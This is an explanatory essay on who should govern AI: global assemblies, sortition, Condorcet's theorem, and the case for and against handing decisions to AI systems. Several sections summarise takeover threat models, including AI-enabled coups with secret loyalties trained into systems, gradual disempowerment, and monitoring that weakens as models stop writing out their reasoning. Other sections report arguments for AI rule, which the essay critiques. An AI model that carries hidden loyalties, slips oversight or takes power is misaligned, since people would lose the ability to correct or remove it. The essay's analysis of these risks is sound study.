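People who never use AI still have a claim to a say, because AI systems can govern them too. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, designed to detect mistaken social security payments, issued so many wrongful debts that the government had to cancel 400,000 of them. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly demanded that families repay child benefits. The demands pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government eventually resigned. These people did not have to use AI themselves to be both affected by it and subjected to it. In a democracy they can at least vote against the government responsible, an option that people harmed by a foreign company's model don't have.

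Future generations can't authorise anyone to represent them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, suggests representing them through "guardian angels", who would vote in the interests of people not yet born. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Roughly, if each angel's vote is weighted by how much the person it represents stands to gain or lose, the option with the largest total gain wins. The angels could also vastly outnumber living voters, so whoever appointed them would in effect rule.

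A more modest approach is to give future people due consideration, above all when a decision is hard to undo. Publishing a model for anyone to copy is one such decision, because future people can't recall the model the way they can repeal a bad law.

Countries without frontier developers can regulate how people use AI at home. Kenya could forbid the lender to use the model, but it has no authority over how the company in San Francisco trains or tests it. The political theorist Anna Stilz objects to proposals like giving Kenyans a say in California. Fung and Gray report that she thinks self-determination belongs to groups who share values and priorities, and that outsiders with influence over a group's decisions can undermine it. Californians could reasonably complain if foreign voters helped to run their schools, but they have less reason to complain about a joint body that dealt only with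 risks that cross borders, such as the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is Miller's remedy of changing which body decides which issues, without giving everyone a vote on everything.

The most awkward problem is how to represent citizens of undemocratic states. If their governments speak for them in a joint body, it lacks legitimacy from the start, because they did not choose those governments. If the body admits only democracies, it excludes billions of people, including everyone in China, which has its own frontier developers. Terry Macdonald, one of the contributors whom Fung and Gray discuss, argues that communities harmed by multinational supply chains are entitled to bypass governments that serve the companies better than their own citizens. Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats the principle as a rule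 for distributing power within institutions, and not just as advice to the powerful about whose interests to consider. An assembly that chose its members directly, by lottery, could bypass governments too, but a dictatorship could keep the organisers out or punish members for what they said.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a way to consult the whole world quickly. She was responding to a statement from July in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Society appeared in it only as a beneficiary. With several years to spare, Landemore would start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible. Since there may not be time, she proposes three tiers:

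- **Consultation through AI platforms.** Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short interim draft of a global constitution for AI.
- **Online deliberation.** Participants from around the world would discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace its recommendations.
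- **Citizens' assemblies.** Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier drafts. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but states and companies that ignored it might damage their reputations. Landemore cites earlier consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as evidence that the first two tiers are feasible.

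She concedes that platform users may be unrepresentative and that a document based on their answers would have limited legitimacy. She replies that every constitutional tradition we now accept began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected that exclusion without voiding the constitutions.

This reply shows that a flawed constitution can be corrected later, but it doesn't show that the first version had the right to bind the people it left out. Women waited generations for the correction, whereas Landemore would start with the platforms because AI may leave us very little time. If time is that short, the interim draft could shape the important decisions before anyone corrects it.

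The size of the platforms doesn't solve the problem either. Meta AI and ChatGPT each have about a billion monthly users, but that is roughly one person in eight, and many people use both. The organisers could give more weight to answers from countries or age groups with few users, but this would not recover the views of people who avoid AI or can't afford a phone. Those people's views may differ from those of users of the same age in the same country. Collecting more answers from users would not fill this gap, but the later tiers could if the organisers recruit participants away from the platforms.

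Landemore also worries about the models that would summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with World Values Survey data from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than those of any society, and they tended to show less moral diversity than the world's people do. Such a model might summarise a Kenyan grandmother's religious objection as a point about personal autonomy.

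Landemore suggests using a team of models, whose disagreements would be recorded, and reporting results by region so that differences don't disappear into a global average. A team is better than a single model, but models that lean the same way won't correct each other, and Landemore admits that a few labs would still control them. Regional results would help, though an average for Africa can hide as much disagreement as one for the world. Her most convincing answer is the second tier, where people check what the models wrote. Even before that, it would be useful to have people in each region read a random sample of the original answers, write their own summary and compare it with the models' version.

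The third tier is the furthest from having official power. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) proposed representative deliberation as a route to global democratic processes. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies.

### Filling 100 seats by lottery

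If organisers allocated the seats in a 100-person global assembly by population, each seat would represent about 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. India and China each have roughly 1.4 billion people and would get 17 or 18 seats apiece. The United States would get four and Europe about nine. Kenya, with about 55 million people, would get about two-thirds of a seat. The United States, China and Europe, where most frontier developers are based, would together hold about 30 seats, and the rest of the world would hold about 70.

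A pure lottery among everyone on Earth would produce these numbers only on average, and it would leave out Kenya about half the time. In practice, many people who are picked also ignore the invitation or can't leave their work or children. Organisers therefore usually send many random invitations, ask the people who accept for details such as age, sex and education, and hold a second lottery among them with quotas.

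Suppose Africa has 18 seats, and 60 women and 300 men there accept the invitation. A simple lottery among these volunteers would seat three women and fifteen men on average. A quota of nine women and nine men corrects the imbalance but gives each woman a 15 percent chance of a seat and each man 3 percent. The organisers give up equal chances among volunteers to get a group that looks more like the population. Quotas for education, income or rural residence work the same way, and every added quota makes it harder to find a group that meets them all.

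Quotas correct imbalances only in the traits that organisers measure. If the 60 women who accepted are more confident or more interested in technology than the women who declined, choosing nine of them by lot won't fix that. A quota for people who never use AI would be well worth adding to an assembly about AI.

A sample of 100 people can represent large groups fairly well. If 30 percent of the world's people hold some view, a perfectly random assembly would usually contain between 21 and 39 members who share it. The sample is much less reliable for small groups and close votes. A minority of 1 percent, which is 80 million people, would have no members in more than a third of such assemblies. If 55 percent of the world favoured a rule, almost one assembly in five would start without a majority for it. Deliberation then changes members' minds, as intended, so their final vote is better evidence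 of what people might think after hearing the arguments than of what they think now.

The number of seats also depends on a country's population, not on how much AI affects it. A country whose economy depends on call centres may have much more to lose from AI than a larger neighbour, but it would get fewer seats. Fung and Gray note that the all-affected principle is arguably more naturally read as giving people influence in proportion to how much they are affected. That reading would be very hard to apply here, because someone would first have to measure how much AI affects each country, and governments would dispute the figures.

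A Kenyan member would not speak for Kenya, either, because other Kenyans did not choose her, can't remove her and may disagree with what she says. In Erman and Furendal's terms, the lottery alone gives the assembly no authority, however closely its members resemble the world's population. The assembly would need a mandate from bodies that citizens have authorised, such as a group of elected parliaments that agreed on what it may decide.

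## Why should humans decide if AI systems could decide better?

City councils, parliaments and assemblies chosen by lottery all leave decisions to people, but an AI system might make some of those decisions better. Suppose a county council asks one to plan the county's hospital services, and the system's plans save more lives for less money than any the councillors produced. One year it recommends closing a small maternity ward. If the system is nearly always right, why should the councillors, or the voters who elected them, be able to keep the ward open?

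Defenders of human control have three main answers:

- Deciding together has value in itself, apart from the quality of the decisions.
- People cannot contest or remove a decision-maker that they cannot hold to account.
- People who give up their part in decisions may lose the means to regain it.

### The value of deciding together

Ezra Klein, writing in *The New York Times*, asks Americans to imagine a button that would put China so far ahead of the United States that Americans could barely follow what was happening in science or the economy. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they could never take their power back. Klein thinks the people building AI hope for a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

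Anyone who would refuse to press the button seems to value control for more than its results. But people could also refuse because they distrust the Chinese government, or because a mistake would be permanent. Many more Americans might press it if the new superpower were certain to be kind and they could reverse the decision later.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has defended what he calls "human chauvinism". In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he argued that humans may keep control of events because their history built the society that AI systems are joining. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that he does not explain what is good about human control. Ball's argument also does not easily explain why a recent immigrant, who did not build the country she lives in, gets an equal vote once she becomes a citizen.

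A better reason for humans to decide is that many public decisions are about what people owe one another. For example, a county may have to decide whether some mothers should travel an hour to give birth so that it can treat more cancer patients. If the residents decide this themselves, the policy expresses their judgement and they can take responsibility for it, which they couldn't do if an AI system chose the policy for them, even if the policy was good.

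This value has limits, though. If closing the ward would save ten lives a year elsewhere, few people would think the residents' interest in deciding for themselves justified keeping it open. That interest counts for more when the residents are choosing the hospitals' aims than when they are choosing how to achieve them.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worries about public decisions that nobody can follow. Algocracy means rule by algorithm. His argument is roughly this:

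- The legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on whether people can take part in the process and understand it.
- Algorithms increasingly make or steer public decisions in ways that leave little room for either.
- Therefore, relying on them threatens legitimacy, even if the results improve.

Some algorithms are hard to follow because a company or agency keeps the code and data secret, which a law could change. Danaher worries more about algorithms so complex that full access to the code and data would not help people understand them.

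If councillors close a maternity ward, residents can ask why and vote them out if the reasons are bad. But if an AI system recommends the closure for reasons the residents cannot understand, they cannot tell whether it made a mistake or noticed something they missed. The better its record, the more sensible it is to assume they missed something. Their objections therefore count for less as the system improves, and they would be slow to find out if its aims went wrong. The system would dominate them in Pettit's sense even while it treated them well.

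People rely on judges whose thoughts nobody can observe and surgeons whose reasoning most patients cannot follow, but other judges and surgeons can assess their decisions and say publicly when a colleague gets it wrong. The only competent critics of an AI system far beyond human ability might be other AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak, an AI researcher, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. That could help a lot, but people would then need a reason to trust the monitor.

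Monitoring may also get harder. Researchers now learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out as they work. Greg Brockman, who runs OpenAI with Altman, expects this written reasoning to become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### When rulers no longer need the public

The claim that lost influence may be impossible to regain depends on why governments listen to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments listen partly because people vote, but also because states have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even autocrats have needed some cooperation.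 Kulveit and colleagues write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations.

The economy depends on people in a similar way. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 percent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money because companies need their work.

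If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would depend less on ordinary people. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and companies would have less reason to serve people who used to live on wages. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. These changes would reinforce each other, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws that might otherwise have slowed them down.

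This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human can, even with AI's help. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems make the decisions instead. Rivals that keep their managers lose business.

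People might be comfortable for much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which humans stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy's direction. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal in the states around them. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems used the same resources more profitably.

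A coup could have a similar result much faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds got in their way, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. Many of the soldiers also held back, which AI soldiers trained to obey the president would not have done.

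Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that armies and ministries then buy. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack its opponents. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies including training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable ones.

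History offers only partial tests of this argument. States funded by oil need less tax from their citizens, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that they tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Haber and Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Even oil states need soldiers and clerks, so this evidence bears only on the part of the argument about taxes.

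Pensioners are a more encouraging case. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But younger voters also have reasons to support pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and every state so far has needed the work of at least some of its people.

The argument is plausible but unproven, and it is awkward for defenders of human control. If it is correct, voters could keep every right they have now and still lose most of their influence, because they could no longer enforce those rights. The title of Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* comes from James Madison's doubt that written limits are enough to restrain power. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

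### The case for handing over

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used this danger to argue for giving AI systems more power. His Astral Codex Ten post *Against Against Handover* distinguishes "handoverism" from successionism. Successionists want AI systems to take over even at humanity's expense, and Alexander opposes them. Handoverism is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best.

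Alexander starts from a liberal view of the state, in which it exists to help people pursue their own goals by providing things such as public order, coordination and redistribution. That makes the state a service provider, and people are happy to automate services. Few would object to robots collecting the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than humans, and Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators differently if AI systems could do their job better.

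Alexander thinks democracy survives because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, and they would not put up with him. Once AI replaces them, someone has to command the AI army. A president who commands it alone can stage a coup, and if the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs must all agree, they can stage one together. Alexander can imagine requiring 51 percent of voters to approve each order with private digital keys, but he doubts that anyone would implement it. He would rather make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy than to any person or group.

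He calls this "Kemalist AI", a name that recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. Humans would still vote for everything they vote for now, but the AI soldiers would ultimately decide what counts as democracy. If a president postponed an election because of a war, and the courts approved but the legislature objected, the soldiers would have to take a side. The Turkish army faced questions like this and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Human soldiers can at least disagree, as some did in Seoul, whereas a million copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake.

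Alexander next imagines a constitutional amendment that lets AI systems run for president. In 2028, voters choose between four familiar politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", which cannot lie, has no wants of its own and knows when to ask for advice. Its policies are closer to your views than any other candidate's. He asks whether you would really reject it for someone worse because it is made of silicon.

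Many people would struggle to say yes. But an AI president's policies cannot be closest to every voter's, because voters disagree. Some would lose the election, as they do now, and would need to be able to oppose the president, expose its failures and replace it next time. Humans would keep the vote in this version, but its value would depend on whether they could still do those things after years of government by something much cleverer than they are.

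In Alexander's "parliament of angels", each citizen trains an AI representative on their political views, perhaps by writing essays or filling in a questionnaire. The representative then votes as the citizen would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating. This would help with the main weakness of direct democracy, which is that voters have no time to read complicated laws. Citizens could also override their representatives and vote on an issue themselves.

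Formally, this version keeps the most human voting. But the AI representatives would trade concessions across many laws, so a citizen who overrode one vote might break a bargain she didn't know about. She also couldn't easily tell whether a surprising vote reflected her own better judgement or a fault in the model. If one company trained everyone's representatives, the same fault could affect millions of votes.

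Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These systems should be philosophically reflective, with values that change as they think. That way, nobody would be stuck forever with the moral errors of 2026. But voters who approved of a system's values at the start would not know what values they were agreeing to in the long run. Human values change too, but people take part in that change by arguing with each other and sometimes persuading each other.

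### Experts and bosses

Much of politics consists of deciding what the state should be for. Even if an AI system provided services better than people do, that would not settle who should give it instructions. Alexander's comparison of legislators with rubbish collectors leaves this out, because everyone agrees on what rubbish collectors are for.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund describes the "expert/boss fallacy", which is to infer that someone who knows better than you may therefore tell you what to do. A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that does not entitle her to take away your cigarettes. Estlund thinks a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss. But he also thinks authority must be justified in a way that all reasonable points of view could accept. Rule by experts fails this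 test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even a group with a good record might share biases that nobody has noticed yet.

This counts against a company that put its AI system in charge because the system was wiser than any government, but not in the same way against Alexander's AI president, whose authority would come from winning an election. Estlund's doubts about identifying experts would then apply to the campaign. Alexander asks his readers to assume that Claude 10 is better in every measurable way, but real voters would have to judge that for themselves, probably with the help of tests run by the company that built it.

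Supporters of handover can find some support in Estlund's own work. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger must obey even though he never agreed to, because refusing to agree would be wrong. If a pandemic were spreading and only an AI system could coordinate the response, perhaps everyone would be in the passenger's position. But the attendant's authority covers only one task and ends when the ambulances arrive.

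Whether a decision to delegate can be reversed matters more than whether the decision-maker is a machine. Democracies often delegate decisions to people who know more than voters do. Central banks set interest rates without a public vote, but legislatures can change their powers and appoint new governors. A county that lets an AI system plan its hospitals for two years is delegating in much the same way. A permanent transfer is different because it takes the choice away from everyone who comes later, including people who were too young to vote. John Stuart Mill thought that a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. A majority that handed over government forever would be giving up other people's freedom as well as its own.

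Alexander's best reply is that refusing to hand decisions over to AI is risky too. He writes that the defenders of freedom must win every time, while a would-be dictator needs to win only once. Suppose the chance of a successful coup is 1 percent a year. Democracy then has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century, and a single handover with a 10 percent chance of going permanently wrong looks better. But if better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, democracy's chance rises to about 90 percent, and the handover loses its advantage. The results of a handover might also get worse over time as the system's values changed. Nobody knows any of these numbers, which is a good reason to avoid irreversible choices while people are still learning them.

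### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments reached the news on 25 November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, also listed remarks Amodei had made over the years and mentioned an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

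Most of the remarks Axios listed were about AI doing particular tasks. Amodei had said that society would want AI to take over in life-critical cases, that AI systems might one day lead research teams, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to the subject of government. It describes, but does not recommend, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans.

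Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called turning governance over to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought this argument applied "word for word" to AI. His position is very close to Estlund's view that knowing better does not give anyone the authority to rule.

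He treated the automation of particular tasks as a separate matter. He wants AI to drive cars and design cancer drugs, but might limit its role in building the next generation of AI and would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

Amodei's denial is good evidence of what he says he believes. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements but wondered what "democratic control" would mean in practice. The denial is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, says that people familiar with discussions at the company still described the belief as common. All the parties also had commercial reasons to care how this looked. Anthropic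 had gone public the week before, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, and the critics Axios named included executives at OpenAI and Meta.

In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all, and that Amodei had already made that choice for everyone. He also quoted Amodei saying on a February podcast that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. Lovely asked whether Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, who wrote the slide, would disavow it. Amodei had not answered when Lovely published.

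Lovely accepts part of the argument for handing decisions to AI. He grants that if robot surgeons became much safer than human ones, it might be wrong to let humans operate. But he objects to a tiny group of technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. He and Amodei seem to agree on this principle, but they disagree about whether companies are already making the choice by building the systems first and promising public control later.

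Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is useful but hard to maintain. Castro (2026) wrote in *Newsweek* that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The AI system that plans the county's hospitals is doing a task, but it is also deciding where women can give birth. If companies and governments automate enough such tasks, AI systems could end up running most of society without anyone having decided that they should.

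This also applies to Anthropic's rivals. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal is fairly concrete, but if the companies set those limits themselves, their executives will keep control.

### What human control takes in practice

To control their hospital services, the county's residents or their representatives would need several powers, including the power to set the system's aims. For example, they would decide how many minutes of extra travel to accept to save a life. They would make that choice themselves, though the system could calculate the consequences of each option.

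Residents would also have to understand enough to judge the results. Few could follow the system's calculations, but they could see its assumptions, the alternatives it rejected and a record of how its past forecasts turned out. Independent experts would need deeper access. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants national governments to get reports on how far AI companies have automated their own work.

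A woman who lives near the maternity ward should be able to contest the closure before someone who can change it. The council should be able to override the system without proving it wrong, since residents may weigh travel and safety differently than the system does. The county should also be able to stop using the system altogether, which requires more than a clause in the contract. If the last human planners retired five years ago and only the supplier can read the data, the council cannot exercise that right. It would have to keep some planners in practice, perhaps by having them write the plan without the system every fifth year.

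A person who only approves the system's outputs may have none of these powers except a nominal override. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments for routine tests. But nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the software had in effect made the decision each time a doctor signed a rejection.

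More time would help, but the reviewer's position is weak for other reasons. She did not choose the aim, and she usually sees one recommendation instead of several options. People will blame her if she overrules the system and something goes wrong, but she can blame the system if she approves a bad recommendation. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require of them. He also warned that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human appears to be responsible.

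A council can check whether its reviewers are in control by mixing deliberately faulty plans in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should also look at what happens to reviewers who reject a plan. If they have to write a long justification for each rejection but can approve a plan with one click, the council has made it fairly clear that it wants them to approve.

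## Does public participation make decisions about AI better?

The moral arguments for giving the public a say would still hold if the public made slightly worse decisions than an AI company's staff, but the practical argument depends on the public making better ones. The best-known version of the practical argument is an eighteenth-century theorem, which is correct but relies on assumptions that are hard to meet for decisions about AI.

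### When majorities are right

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet analyzed group votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters make mistakes independently. He showed that a majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

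If three voters are each right 55 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 16.6 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 57.5 percent of the time. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them.

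If voters choose independently between two options and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time with 101 voters and about 99.9 percent with 1,001. But if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a larger group does worse. The majority is right about 16 percent of the time with 101 voters and almost never with 1,001.

As Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem applies to experts too. A panel of 101 experts who are each right 60 percent of the time would reach the correct answer about 98 percent of the time, far more often than a citizens' assembly of 101 people who are each right 55 percent of the time. An electorate of 1,001 people at 55 percent would be right more often than the panel. The theorem therefore gives more support to referendums than to the assemblies that some people want to decide about AI.

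It also requires that the question have a correct answer. Whether a model can help amateurs write working malware has one, even if nobody learns it for years, but whether an assistant should refuse to buy meat may not. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, because the case for letting the public choose an AI system's values starts from uncertainty about whether questions about values have correct answers.

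People who share a misconception about a technical question can easily do worse than a coin flip at answering it. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes two distortions in public discussion of AI: stories that exaggerate its dangers and stories that oversell its abilities. Someone who believes either kind will tend to be wrong in a predictable direction.

Voters' judgments are even less likely to be independent. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions the news and chatbots point people towards the right answer, so that each voter is right 61 percent of the time. On the other 30 percent they mislead people, and each voter is right 41 percent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 percent of the time (0.7 × 61 + 0.3 × 41). But a very large electorate will nearly always be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it will be right about 70 percent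 of the time overall, even if more people vote.

In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures, and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students became more confident. Chatbots could have this effect on a much larger scale. A fault in ChatGPT or Meta AI could mislead many voters in the same direction, and both belong to companies with a commercial interest in decisions about AI.

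Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem that allow for some dependence between voters. Steingrüber and Baum accept this but think advocates of democracy have to show that the weaker assumptions hold for the decision in question. For most decisions about AI, nobody has tried to show this.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hélène Landemore made a different argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013), long before she proposed a global constitution for AI. She argued that groups solve problems well when their members see them differently, and that this "cognitive diversity" can matter more than each member's ability. Nobody knows in advance which perspective will help with a future problem, so it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people.

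One of her examples is a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where people kept getting mugged. Residents and officials pooled their ideas and eventually settled on solar-powered lamps, a solution no participant had arrived with.

Landemore relies partly on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each searcher has three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. The searcher checks the point 2 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 7, then 11, and repeats this until no step leads to a higher point. In a group, the next searcher starts where the last one stopped.

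Hong and Page compared the ten searchers with the best individual scores to ten picked at random. The random group scored about two points higher on average. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random group usually included one that could get further.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it needed an extra assumption and that, once repaired, it was close to trivial. In a large enough population, the "best" group consists of copies of the single best searcher, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. A large random group wins because, also by assumption, it contains, for every point except the highest, someone who can improve on it. Thompson thought that even the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

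Thompson's criticism weakens the theorem more than the simulation, which can still illustrate how similar experts get stuck together. But Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulation in 2019 with smoother landscapes, in which a method that works on one problem is more likely to work on others. On these landscapes, the groups of top performers often did better. Testing whether a model can write malware probably resembles these smoother landscapes, because skill at it carries over from one model to the next. Anticipating what a billion people will do with a chatbot may be closer to the random landscape of the original simulation.

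Another limit that matters for AI is that the model's searchers all agree about which of two solutions is better. People who disagree about whether to release an AI system often disagree about which outcome is better, so they may not recognise an improvement when someone shows them one.

### What affected people notice

One argument for public participation is that people who live with a system notice harms that its developers miss. As a student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

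The companies employed many people who knew more about machine learning than the average user, but those employees had not noticed a problem that was obvious to someone whose face the software could not detect. Buolamwini was also a trained computer scientist, which helped her prove the problem existed. The case supports combining technical expertise with the experience of people affected by the software, rather than replacing one with the other.

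Steingrüber and Baum discuss a related claim, that people know what is good for them better than experts in ethics do. Sceptics answer with cases where voters seem to have acted against their own interests, and Steingrüber and Baum mention Brexit and the climate crisis. Such examples are contentious, but they show that people can know how a rule harms them without knowing which rule would help. For example, a translator can describe how machine translation has affected her income but may not know whether a tax on AI profits would restore it.

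Companies can also collect this knowledge without sharing power, by hiring more varied testers, paying people to report faults or holding consultations. The argument supports democracy only if companies would ignore what they learn, which is more likely when fixing a harm is expensive. It is weakest for harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because no one has experience of them.

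### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without considering the evidence. The defendant could rightly complain, and Brennan thinks people governed by ignorant voters have the same complaint. Voters have little reason to become informed, because a single vote almost never changes an election.

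Estlund's point that expertise entitles nobody to rule does not fully answer Brennan's argument. Brennan claims only that ignorant people have no right to impose their mistakes on others, not that knowledgeable people have earned power. He discusses several remedies. One is to give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another is to survey people's preferences, knowledge and backgrounds, and then estimate statistically what the same population would want if it were well informed.

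AI seems like a good case for expert leadership. Frontier models are technically difficult, most people have no reason to study them, and mistakes could be severe. Ter-Minassian presents a similar case, drawing on the physicist Étienne Klein, who stresses that scientists establish truths by testing them, not by voting. As an example, she says that epidemiologists' expertise necessarily took precedence over public opinion when governments imposed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

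The example shows a limit of expertise. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections would follow if schools stayed open, but they had no special knowledge of whether preventing those infections was worth a lost year of school. Governments that had much the same science answered that question differently. Ter-Minassian herself thinks that many decisions about AI need less technical knowledge than people assume, because they concern effects on privacy or work that anyone can understand.

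A second difficulty for expert rule is that many of the people who know a frontier model best work for the company that wants to sell it. Brennan's test would not filter out their interests and could even give them more weight, since AI researchers would presumably do well on questions about AI.

His point about voters' incentives is harder to dismiss, but it applies much less to citizens' assemblies. *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) compares democratic methods by how they use people's attention. A referendum requires a little attention from everyone on each question, while a representative deliberative process, such as a citizens' assembly, requires a lot from perhaps 40 to 500 people, who are paid for their time. Each member has real influence over the result, so learning about the subject is worth the effort.

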